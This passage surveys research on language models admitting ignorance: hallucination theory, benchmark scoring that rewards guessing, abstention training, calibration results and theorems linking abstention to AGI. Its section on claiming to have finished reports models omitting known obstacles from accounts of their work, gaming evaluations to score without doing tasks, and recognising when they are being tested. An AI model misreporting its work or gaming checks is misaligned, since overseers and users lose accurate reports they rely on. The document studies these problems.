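*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) more directly compares what a model says it knows with what it can answer. One prompt asks a question, and a separate prompt asks only whether the model knows the answer, "Yes" or "No". The model overclaims if it says "Yes" but answers wrongly, and it fails to report knowledge it has if it says "No" but answers correctly. Both prompts also exist in Chinese and Korean, so they can be used to check whether a model's claims about its knowledge change with the language.

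### Why pretraining produces guesses

Much of this behaviour comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Kalai and Vempala argue that a good base model, the product of this stage, has to make some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. Some birthdays appear many times in the training text, some once, and others never. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common the missing ones are. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample concern birthdays that appear only once, then about a fifth of further birthday statements would concern birthdays not in the sample.

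A calibrated base model generates each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text, so about a fifth of its birthday statements will also be about birthdays that were not in its training data. The model has no information about which date belongs to which of these people, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to training text that contains abstentions. For facts of this kind, with at least 99% probability,

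$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose fact appears only once, $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration. Suppose the training text has a billion birthday examples, and 200 million of them are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. Then $s$ is 0.2, and with $W$ = 364 the next two terms are each about 0.005. A perfectly calibrated model would get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong if each question came up as often as it does in the text.

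This argument uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to describe how often the model generates various statements rather than whether its stated confidence in an answer is accurate. A base model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, which would be an excellent internal signal of ignorance. The error arises when the software draws one of those dates and prints it without qualification.

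Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. If someone writes that they don't know a neighbour's birthday, the sentence reflects that person's ignorance, which may have little to do with what the model has failed to learn.

Kalai and Vempala think hallucination is avoidable, despite the title of their paper. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would predict ordinary text very badly, and pretraining aims to make a model predict such text well. In later training, a developer can accept worse prediction to get fewer false statements.

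The argument doesn't cover every hallucination either. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on publishers' sites and in reading lists, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. Other errors don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. For a question like that, working out the answer is better than abstaining.

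### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading discourages this, because a model can earn a point by guessing but never by abstaining. They checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its instructions an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

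Benchmarks encourage guessing partly because developers use the scores to choose among training data, designs and finished models, so a version that guesses is more likely to be chosen. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

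Guessing trivially maximises accuracy, but there is less evidence about how strongly this influences developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its predecessor scored slightly better on accuracy, so accuracy is clearly not the only consideration. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another source of pressure. During post-training, developers often use a second model to score replies, and if it gives higher scores to long and confident ones, the assistant learns to invent detail. Fixing the benchmarks would not solve this problem.

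Post-training also affects how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before this stage and less so afterwards. The problem may be fairly easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's post-trained models also looked miscalibrated, but that changing the temperature, a single setting that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities, largely fixed this on several tests.

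Kalai and colleagues propose adding a stated penalty for errors to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because separate tests for hallucination rarely influence which model looks best. In the 2026 version, they call benchmarks with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and acknowledge as a drawback that chatbot users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model could become good at following stated penalties and still bluff when none is stated.

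### Checking for consistency

The same paper tested whether the proposed scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first; otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results per 100 SimpleQA questions with no scoring rule in the prompt. The figures for wrong answers and coverage are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

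| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Coverage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 99% → 70% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 93% → 56% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 96% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 67% → 54% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 avoided 30 errors but lost 7 right answers, a trade most users would presumably accept. On accuracy alone, though, all four models scored lower with the safeguard. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, it helped because the model used the comparison to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

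A consistency check works best on errors that change from one attempt to the next. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) report that many hallucinations are random guesses that change with the wording of the prompt, rather than lasting misconceptions. Asking twice will often expose a guess, but a model with a firm misconception is likely to repeat the same wrong answer. The check also requires generating a second answer and comparing it with the first.

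### A token for "I don't know"

Training can build abstention into the model itself, so that one attempt is enough. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, a paper led from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, added a single new token to the vocabulary to stand for "I don't know". They then continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next token was wrong, the training target moved partly from the right token to the new one. The share that moved was

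$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the model's probability for the right token and $p_{\text{top}}$ is its highest probability for any token. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 15%. Then $\lambda$ is 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% "France" and 37.5% "I don't know". The factor of one half ensures that the right token always keeps at least half of the target. If "France" is already the top prediction, nothing moves, and a further term penalises any probability on the new token, to discourage needless abstention.

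The share is largest when the model is confidently wrong, so the method trains the model to predict its own mistakes as well as report uncertainty. The method is similar in this way to the extra output that Kadavath and colleagues trained, but it doesn't need a set of questions with marked answers.

The main test used Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and a billion tokens of additional training. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the researchers rephrased as unfinished sentences, the original model completed 52% correctly and 48% wrongly. With the new token it still got 52% right, but only about 20% wrong, because it abstained on the other 28%. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but right answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%, and the model answered only about 26% of the questions. The same extra training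 without the new token barely changed either result.

Simpler methods sometimes came close to the new token. On TriviaQA, drawing several answers from the original model and accepting one only if most agreed also got about 52% right, with about 24% wrong. A cutoff on the probability of the first token got only 41% right. The new token made slightly fewer errors than sampling and avoids generating several answers. In the two smallest models tested, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, it caused the share of right answers to collapse.

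In HPI's *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, an interview about the work, Dobler points out that a question may have several correct answers and that creative writing has no defined right or wrong. This affects training as well as use, because a model can fail to predict the next word after "She opened the door and saw a" without being ignorant of anything. The method still treats the miss as a reason to say "I don't know".

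### Rewards for abstaining and for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly by using a score that penalises errors. This trains the model towards the threshold rule, whereas right-or-wrong scoring would encourage guessing.

How many questions a model declines depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, a model that follows the rule declines 20 questions that it would answer with 40% success, giving up 8 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. The penalty could also hinder learning. A model that solves a hard problem in three attempts out of ten would score higher by declining it, and might then stop producing the successful attempts it could have learned from.

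Another approach leaves coverage alone and rewards the model for stating an accurate confidence with each answer. A proper score is not enough for this, because the model can learn to answer everything wrong with almost no confidence, as the one trained with logarithmic loss did. A reward can discourage this by also giving a point for being right:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2$$

As before, $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is $p$, reporting $q = p$ is still the best policy and gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

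A model trained this way can answer every question, and whoever deploys it can choose a confidence cutoff later, perhaps 90% for medical advice and none for a pub quiz. But if the model has no signal that separates its likely successes from its likely failures, the best it can do under this reward is to give its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as System A does. A cutoff won't help then, because every answer will have the same confidence.

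## How often current models admit that they do not know

Commercial models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. In October 2026, on a large test of factual knowledge, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to about 4% of the questions it did not get right, compared with about 69% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But the test covers only one reason a model might lack an answer, and a model that handles that case well may still handle others badly.

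### Four kinds of ignorance

Tests of admitted ignorance use four kinds of question, and a plain "I don't know" is the best reply to only one of them.

- A question may ask for a fact that the model lacks, such as the year a small museum opened. The model should say that it doesn't know, or look the answer up.
- It may rest on a false premise, such as that Albert Einstein won two Nobel Prizes. The model should point out that he won one.
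- It may leave out necessary information. Nobody can work out when a train will arrive from its speed alone, so the model should ask how far it has to travel.
- It may have no answer that anybody knows, like a question about whether Legendre's conjecture is true. The model should say that the problem is open.

Only the museum question directly tests self-knowledge. A model trained on enough text about Einstein can correct the false premise without assessing its own knowledge. The kinds of question also overlap, because a model that lacks information about how many prizes someone won cannot detect a wrong number in a question.

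### Facts the model lacks

The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual recall, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, the new version drops questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with 600 that were already public, and corrects some that were ambiguous or wrong. Models answer in their own words, without tools, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

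The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each error carries a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports the results for Google's newest model, which had the best net score, and Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, adds those for Fable 5.1. The table also shows what the same answers would have scored with higher penalties for errors. Entries that Artificial Analysis does not list were calculated from its published figures. The last two columns are rounded to the nearest 5 because the higher penalties magnify rounding errors.

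| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at a penalty of 3 | Score at a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 | 0 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 15 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 11% | 54 | 45 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 | 40 | 30 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if errors carry no penalty, Carbon ranks first at penalties of 1 and 3, and Argon ranks first at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would have scored about as well by declining to answer every question. A model that was told about the higher penalty might decline more often, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 did on SimpleQA. These columns therefore score how the models behaved on this test, which may not be the best they can do.

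Carbon got about 10 more questions per 100 right than Argon and about 2 more wrong. Carbon may know more, or Google may have made it more likely to answer when it is unsure, and the totals fit either explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but this confuses the net score, which is highest for Carbon, with the hallucination rate, which is lowest for Argon.

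The hallucination rate can also be misleading. A model that got only 12% of the questions right and 22% wrong would make as many mistakes as Fable 5.1, but its rate would be 25% instead of 69%, because it would decline far more questions. A model that knows very little can have an even lower rate. In an older edition of its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined almost everything.

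Familiarity with the public questions does not seem to explain the scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. However, these results date from the launch of version 1.1, before developers could have trained on the new public questions.

### Progress since 2025

When the benchmark's original version appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models got more questions right than wrong, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy at launch, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic led on the net score because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did mainly because of their models' accuracy.

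Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a net score of 13. It answered 56% of the questions correctly and about 40% incorrectly, so it rarely declined to answer. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33 with almost the same accuracy, 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer wrong answers, which fell to about 22%. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model admit ignorance more often without making it more knowledgeable or losing many right answers.

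The best score on version 1.1 is Carbon's 54. It is not directly comparable with 33, because the new questions are harder. Most models score lower on them than on the old ones, so the improvement is probably real and larger than the 21-point difference suggests.

AA-Omniscience uses single questions with short answers. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany built the HalluHard test to study models in conditions closer to ordinary use, as The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asks two follow-up questions after each. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 53.8% without web search and 38.2% with it.

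A model that recognises a gap in its knowledge should be able to fill it by searching. On the research questions, searching cut Opus 4.5's rate of citing works that don't exist from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of citing works that don't support the claim from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who checked only that each cited work exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

Larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard. The rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5, and among Claude models it fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 60% for Opus. But larger models also know more, so these figures do not show that they are better at recognising what they don't know. Longer reasoning helped only up to a point, because it also led to longer answers with more claims to get wrong.

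### Confidence on very hard questions

AA-Omniscience records whether a model declines to answer, but not how confident it was in the answers it gave. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in early 2025, models must state their confidence in every answer. Leading models were inaccurate and badly calibrated on it from the start. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of February 2026, including those for several models from around the time of the launch. The calibration error is related to the ECE.

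| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

The last column suggests that the fall in calibration error from about 80% to about 50% does not reflect real progress in self-knowledge. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error (or somewhat less, depending on how the error is averaged). By this estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 96% confident on average in answers that were wrong more than half the time, no less confident than Amazon's much weaker Nova Pro. Gemini's calibration error is lower mainly because more of its confident answers are right. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro are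 a little less confident, but 80% is still very high for a model that gets a third of its answers right.

Errors in the test may explain some of this overconfidence. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and looks overconfident, which presumably happens more often to strong models. A cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, should reduce the problem. Artificial Analysis runs this set with the original prompt, so it still asks models for their confidence, but it reports only accuracy. Publishing the calibration error too would show whether the late-2026 models have become less overconfident.

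### Questions that nobody should answer as asked

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets covering questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers, as well as subjective questions and questions whose answers have gone out of date. The researchers, mostly at Meta, tested 20 leading models of the time and found that making models larger did little to help them abstain.

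They also found that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, which this training focuses on. One plausible reason is that nearly every training exercise has an answer, so a model learns to keep going until it finds one. When a problem lacks a necessary number, the model may make one up.

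*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not. If this is right, the models are failing to act on the signal or report it, and a developer could correct this without first teaching them to detect unsolvable problems. The paper proposes a method for doing so.

Both studies predate the 2026 models, so neither shows whether those models still have the weakness. Encouragingly, Argon and Carbon had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience while running with high reasoning effort, so reasoning at length evidently does not prevent a model from declining to answer. But every question on that test has an answer, and a model that admits when it doesn't know one might still invent an answer to a question that has none.

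It is therefore hard to say how far skill at admitting one kind of ignorance carries over to another. The most direct test would be to ask the same models all four kinds of question, but the published AbstentionBench results cannot be matched with AA-Omniscience scores for models that came out a year later. The available figures suggest that the skill carries over poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model on the original AA-Omniscience, where it declined or only partly answered about half of the questions it didn't get right, but it was almost certain of its wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam.

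Even two tests of the same kind can rank models differently. On SimpleQA, with a prompt that did not mention scoring, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it did not get right, and Grok 4 to about 92%. On AA-Omniscience the order was reversed and the gap was wider, with 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. The choice of questions or the wording of the prompt must matter a good deal. Scores probably carry over no better from missing facts to false premises than they do from one set of missing facts to another.

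### Claiming to have finished

On a long task, a model can also hide its ignorance by presenting an incomplete result as complete. *Proof or Bluff?*, a 2025 study of olympiad mathematics, refers to this problem in its title. A flawed proof can look much like a sound one, and an expert needs far longer to check a proof than to check a date.

Models have since become much better at this kind of mathematics. In one set of results that Doroshenko lists in a newsletter, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scores about 51% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, third among seven models. But the score does not show whether the model presented its failed attempts as finished proofs. If it presented good and bad proofs with equal confidence, a reader would still have to check them all.

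*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for its two latest models, the safety report that accompanies their release. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A user would take such a report to mean that nothing went wrong. The failure is in the reporting, since the models had already detected the obstacles.

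The same model can do well on a closely related measure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes tests by the start-up Gray Swan in which models could get a high score without doing the assigned task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%. A model that rarely fakes results can apparently still leave problems out of its account of the work.

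Anthropic found a different weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Teams of biologists used the model in a planning exercise, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the conclusion that it was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how much small variations on existing work added. To avoid this, a model would have to recognise how little it knows about what others have already tried, and quizzes with fixed answers do not test that.

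Google's claims are harder to assess. Thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, accepts that Argon hallucinates less but complains that the safety report gives scores without explaining what they mean and changes which older model it compares Argon with so that Argon always wins. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* says Google also reports progress on a test of "unsupported claims". The independent AA-Omniscience results are better evidence that Google's models now decline to answer more often, though they cover only short factual questions.

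According to the cards, both GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon show more signs than their predecessors of recognising when someone is testing them. If a model has learned that tests reward caution, it might admit ignorance more readily in a test than in ordinary use, which is a reason to be careful with all of these figures.

Tests of long tasks could directly measure how often models admit failure, but their rules often discourage such admissions. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, a model acts as an office worker on business projects that would take people weeks. It can give up by calling a tool and stating a reason, but the instructions reserve this for impossible tasks and forbid using it "to escape difficulty". A model that estimates a 10% chance of success is therefore supposed to submit something anyway, and it has a strong incentive to make the result look finished.

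The company's version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, comes closer to rewarding restraint. Graders check each document against the source material, and one serious fabrication loses all credit for the task, even if the work meets every other requirement. A model that left a gap and said so could still lose marks, but it would gain nothing by filling the gap with a made-up precedent.

### Whether capability and admitted ignorance rise together

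Among the four models in the AA-Omniscience table, the more accurate a model is, the higher its hallucination rate. All four are near the top on the net score, which a model can achieve either by knowing a great deal or by making few mistakes. Selecting models by this score tends to produce a trade-off between the two, even if none exists among models in general, so the pattern does not mean that knowledge makes a model less willing to admit ignorance.

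General capability differs from factual recall and is a poor guide to how a model handles ignorance. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Argon scores 50 on it and Fable 5.1 scores 49, although their hallucination rates are at opposite ends of the table. GPT-6 Astra scores 57. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 98% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Yet its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 50%, the same as Opus 5.5's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Astra's factuality as state of the art. That could be true of its answers overall even if the model is prone to guessing when it doesn't know.

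Weaker models have sometimes admitted ignorance most readily. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's model scored 48 on an earlier version of the index, compared with 57 for the leaders, but set a record on AA-Omniscience with a hallucination rate of 22%. A later update lowered the rate to 17%, according to Artificial Analysis, whose leaderboard at that point showed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy.

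Both have improved over time, but unevenly. The lowest hallucination rate among leading models fell from 17% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones. The models with the highest accuracy have made much less progress. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had hallucination rates of 81% and 64% in 2025, and Fable 5.1, the most accurate model since October 2026, has a rate of about 69%. If greater capability automatically brought self-knowledge, the most knowledgeable models should have improved far more. The jump from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that the developer's choices matter more.

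Admitted ignorance counts toward the Intelligence Index, so the index is not a fully independent measure for this comparison. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Carbon is first with 59 points, one ahead of Opus 5.5, but its lower hallucination rate gives it an advantage of about two points. Without the hallucination component, Opus 5.5 would probably have come first.

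## Whether admitting ignorance is necessary or sufficient for general intelligence

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more factual questions correctly than any other model on AA-Omniscience, and it guesses on most of the others. If admitting ignorance were necessary for general intelligence, this guessing alone would rule it out as an AGI. Bastounis and colleagues make the most elaborate argument that admitting ignorance is necessary, in a set of theorems they call the consistent reasoning paradox.

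### The consistent reasoning paradox

By their definition, a system reasons consistently if it always replies and, whenever it solves a problem in one wording, also solves it in every equivalent wording. A system that is allowed to abstain still counts as consistent if it replies "I don't know" to some of the wordings. People seem to manage this with everyday arithmetic. Anyone who can tell that Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, can still tell when the question mentions John first.

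In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver $a_1$ and $a_2$ per second, and the doctor wants to finish as soon as possible. The doctor should use only the faster treatment. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, that means giving the second treatment for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, any split is equally good.

The difficulty comes from how a question can state the rates. Under a definition Turing published in 1936, a question can give a number as a computer program that prints it to any requested accuracy. Many programs describe 1/2, and questions that differ only in which of these programs they use are equivalent.

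A simplified case shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the first rate is exactly 1/2, and the second is either 1/2 as well or very slightly higher or lower. A solver has to answer every question of this kind. An opponent writes a program for the second rate that contains a copy of the solver's own code:

1. The program runs the copy on the very question in which the program appears.
2. As long as the copy is still working, the program prints 1/2.
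3. Once the copy answers, the program prints a number slightly above or below 1/2, whichever makes the answer wrong. The longer the copy took, the smaller the change, so everything printed before is still accurate enough.

If the solver chooses the first treatment, the second is slightly faster, and vice versa. If the solver never answers, the rates are equal and any answer would have been right. A solver that always answers therefore gets this question wrong, however much time and memory it has.

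Bastounis and colleagues prove results of this kind for several standard optimisation problems. Any solver that always gives an answer fails on infinitely many questions. If such a solver is written in MATLAB, they can construct a question it fails on that is at most 3,300 characters longer than the solver's code.

A narrower program can do better on the same problems if each one comes in only one wording. It stores the wording of the equal-rates problem and answers it with any split. For every other problem, it computes both rates to more and more digits until one is clearly larger. It is never wrong, but if someone rewords the equal-rates problem, the new wording doesn't match the stored one and the program compares digits forever. The paradox is that a narrow program can be right about every problem in a collection, even though no program that accepts all the wordings can always answer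 and always be right.

The solution is to add a time limit. The program compares the two rates for, say, ten minutes. If it finds a difference, it gives the answer and can explain it. Otherwise it says "I don't know". It is never wrong, and with a long enough limit it will answer any given question except the equal-rates problem, for which it always says "I don't know".

Any system that never errs divides questions into those it can answer and those on which it always abstains. Bastounis and colleagues call this division the system's "I don't know" function. For the dosage program, they prove that no other program can compute this function in advance, that is, tell from a question whether the search will ever succeed. The system has to try for a while and then give up, as they say people do. The familiarity circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku instead determines whether to answer before any attempt.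 A rule like that could still be free of errors, but it would have to decline some questions that a longer search would answer.

They also conclude that an AGI "cannot be 'almost sure'". Suppose a second program used random numbers to check the solver's answers, and was right more than half the time on every question. Another program could then work through the possible random numbers, take the majority verdict, and be right every time, which they prove is impossible. This result is compatible with calibrated confidence, because it only rules out a guarantee that holds for each question, including those that an opponent has rigged. Calibration is an average over many questions, so a system can be right on 95% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence even if it has no chance on the rigged ones.

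### What "trustworthy" adds

The theorems Bastounis and colleagues prove make abstaining necessary only for a "trustworthy" AGI, one that never answers incorrectly. No person meets this standard, and the theorems don't rule out an AGI that sometimes guesses wrong.

In the abstract of a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, Hansen (2026) makes the stronger claim that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, will never be achievable without what he now calls an "indeterminacy function". This function determines when the system is correct and when it cannot answer with full confidence. His claim doesn't follow from the theorems, because a system that made half as many mistakes as the best human experts would surpass them while still making some.

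The link between the theorems and AGI is also weaker than it looks. Bastounis and colleagues argue that an AGI must pass the Turing test, and that passing it requires consistent reasoning about arithmetic. But the judge compares the machine with a person, and a person would probably give up or make a mistake on a dosage question that contained thousands of lines of code. They also argue that an AGI must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of 00…01 however many zeros it had. But that question is easy to answer from its last line, so it doesn't show that people can handle every question of that length.

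The guaranteed errors may not matter much either. In the simplified case, the solver picks the wrong treatment, but the two rates are so close that either treatment would finish at almost the same time. Bastounis and colleagues show chatbots from 2024 answering one dosage question correctly and another incorrectly, but chatbots of that period made many arithmetic mistakes that can be explained without the theorem. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, which uses the paradox to argue for better benchmarks, accepts that current models do not reason consistently in the formal sense. It also warns that the kind of confidence cutoff developers use is not the theorem's "I don't know" function.

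A system that never errs also answers fewer questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers systems that reply "Yes", "No" or "Abstain". A long enough search would settle any statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can either prove or refute. Yet no program that always replies can say "Yes" to every provable statement and "No" to every refutable one, so it must abstain on some of them or get some wrong. A program with no limit on its search could settle them all, but it would never stop on a statement that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Imamura presents this as a direct consequence of classical results, and notes that it doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only.

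Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, which almost reverses the ignorance criterion. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain; trusted if people assume it is accurate; and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

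In the simplest version of the proof, system A assesses whether programs always finish. Someone writes a program, G, that runs A on G itself. If A outputs that G finishes, G runs for ever, and otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A cannot output that G finishes, because G would then run for ever. So A outputs a different answer, and G stops. A person who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G finishes, but A can never output that conclusion.

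The person's proof depends on the assumption that A never errs. The definition of "human-level" is also extremely strict, since A has to match people on every problem, including one built from A's own code. Few individual people would qualify, because each of us fails at problems that somebody else can solve. Still, the result makes infallibility look like an odd requirement for an AGI, because a system that never errs must sometimes abstain, and under this definition abstaining stops it from being human-level.

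### Long tasks

A more practical argument for necessity starts from the fact that errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps, each step has a 98% chance of being right, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

If it catches and repairs half of its errors, only 1% of steps go wrong for good, and the probability rises to

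$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

Catching nine errors in ten would raise it to about 90%.

All of this gain comes from the repairs. If the agent could only stop and report an error, it would still finish 36% of jobs correctly. It would stop and admit the problem in about 32% of jobs, and miss its first error in the other 32%. The user would much prefer this to silent failure in 64% of jobs, but the agent would complete no more jobs correctly.

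An agent could also reach 61% without self-monitoring if it made half as many errors and noticed none of them, or if other software caught its errors. The blog post *The Missing Piece of AGI* (2025) describes coding agents that invented functions when working with products from the software company Convex. A separate program then checked the code and caught many common mistakes. The post argues that an AGI must know when it doesn't know, partly because few other fields have such a program. That seems a fair point about most kinds of work. The post also claims that language models fundamentally cannot detect gaps in their own knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the signals that Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022.

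Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, argued in *2026: This is AGI*, published that January, that AGI had arrived. The firm defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and argues that agents now have this ability because, like people, they can work alone for hours, making mistakes and fixing them. In its example, an agent looking for someone to fill a job drops several leads that come to nothing and settles on one candidate after 31 minutes. The firm admits that agents hallucinate and sometimes go confidently in the wrong direction. Although it describes agents working for hours, it estimates that they can work reliably for only about 30 minutes.

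In *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, a newspaper column from the same month, AI scientist and investor Lewis Liu rejects the claim. He showed ChatGPT 5.2 and other models a screenshot of the Wikipedia page about the Greenland crisis, then in the news, and every model responded that it was fabricated. When he cited real news reports, ChatGPT replied that he should "relax" because the crisis was not real. Liu objects that the models kept defending a wrong answer instead of expressing uncertainty. He also sees a gap in metacognition in the way they treat fixed facts, such as a customer's shirt size, as things they can make up.

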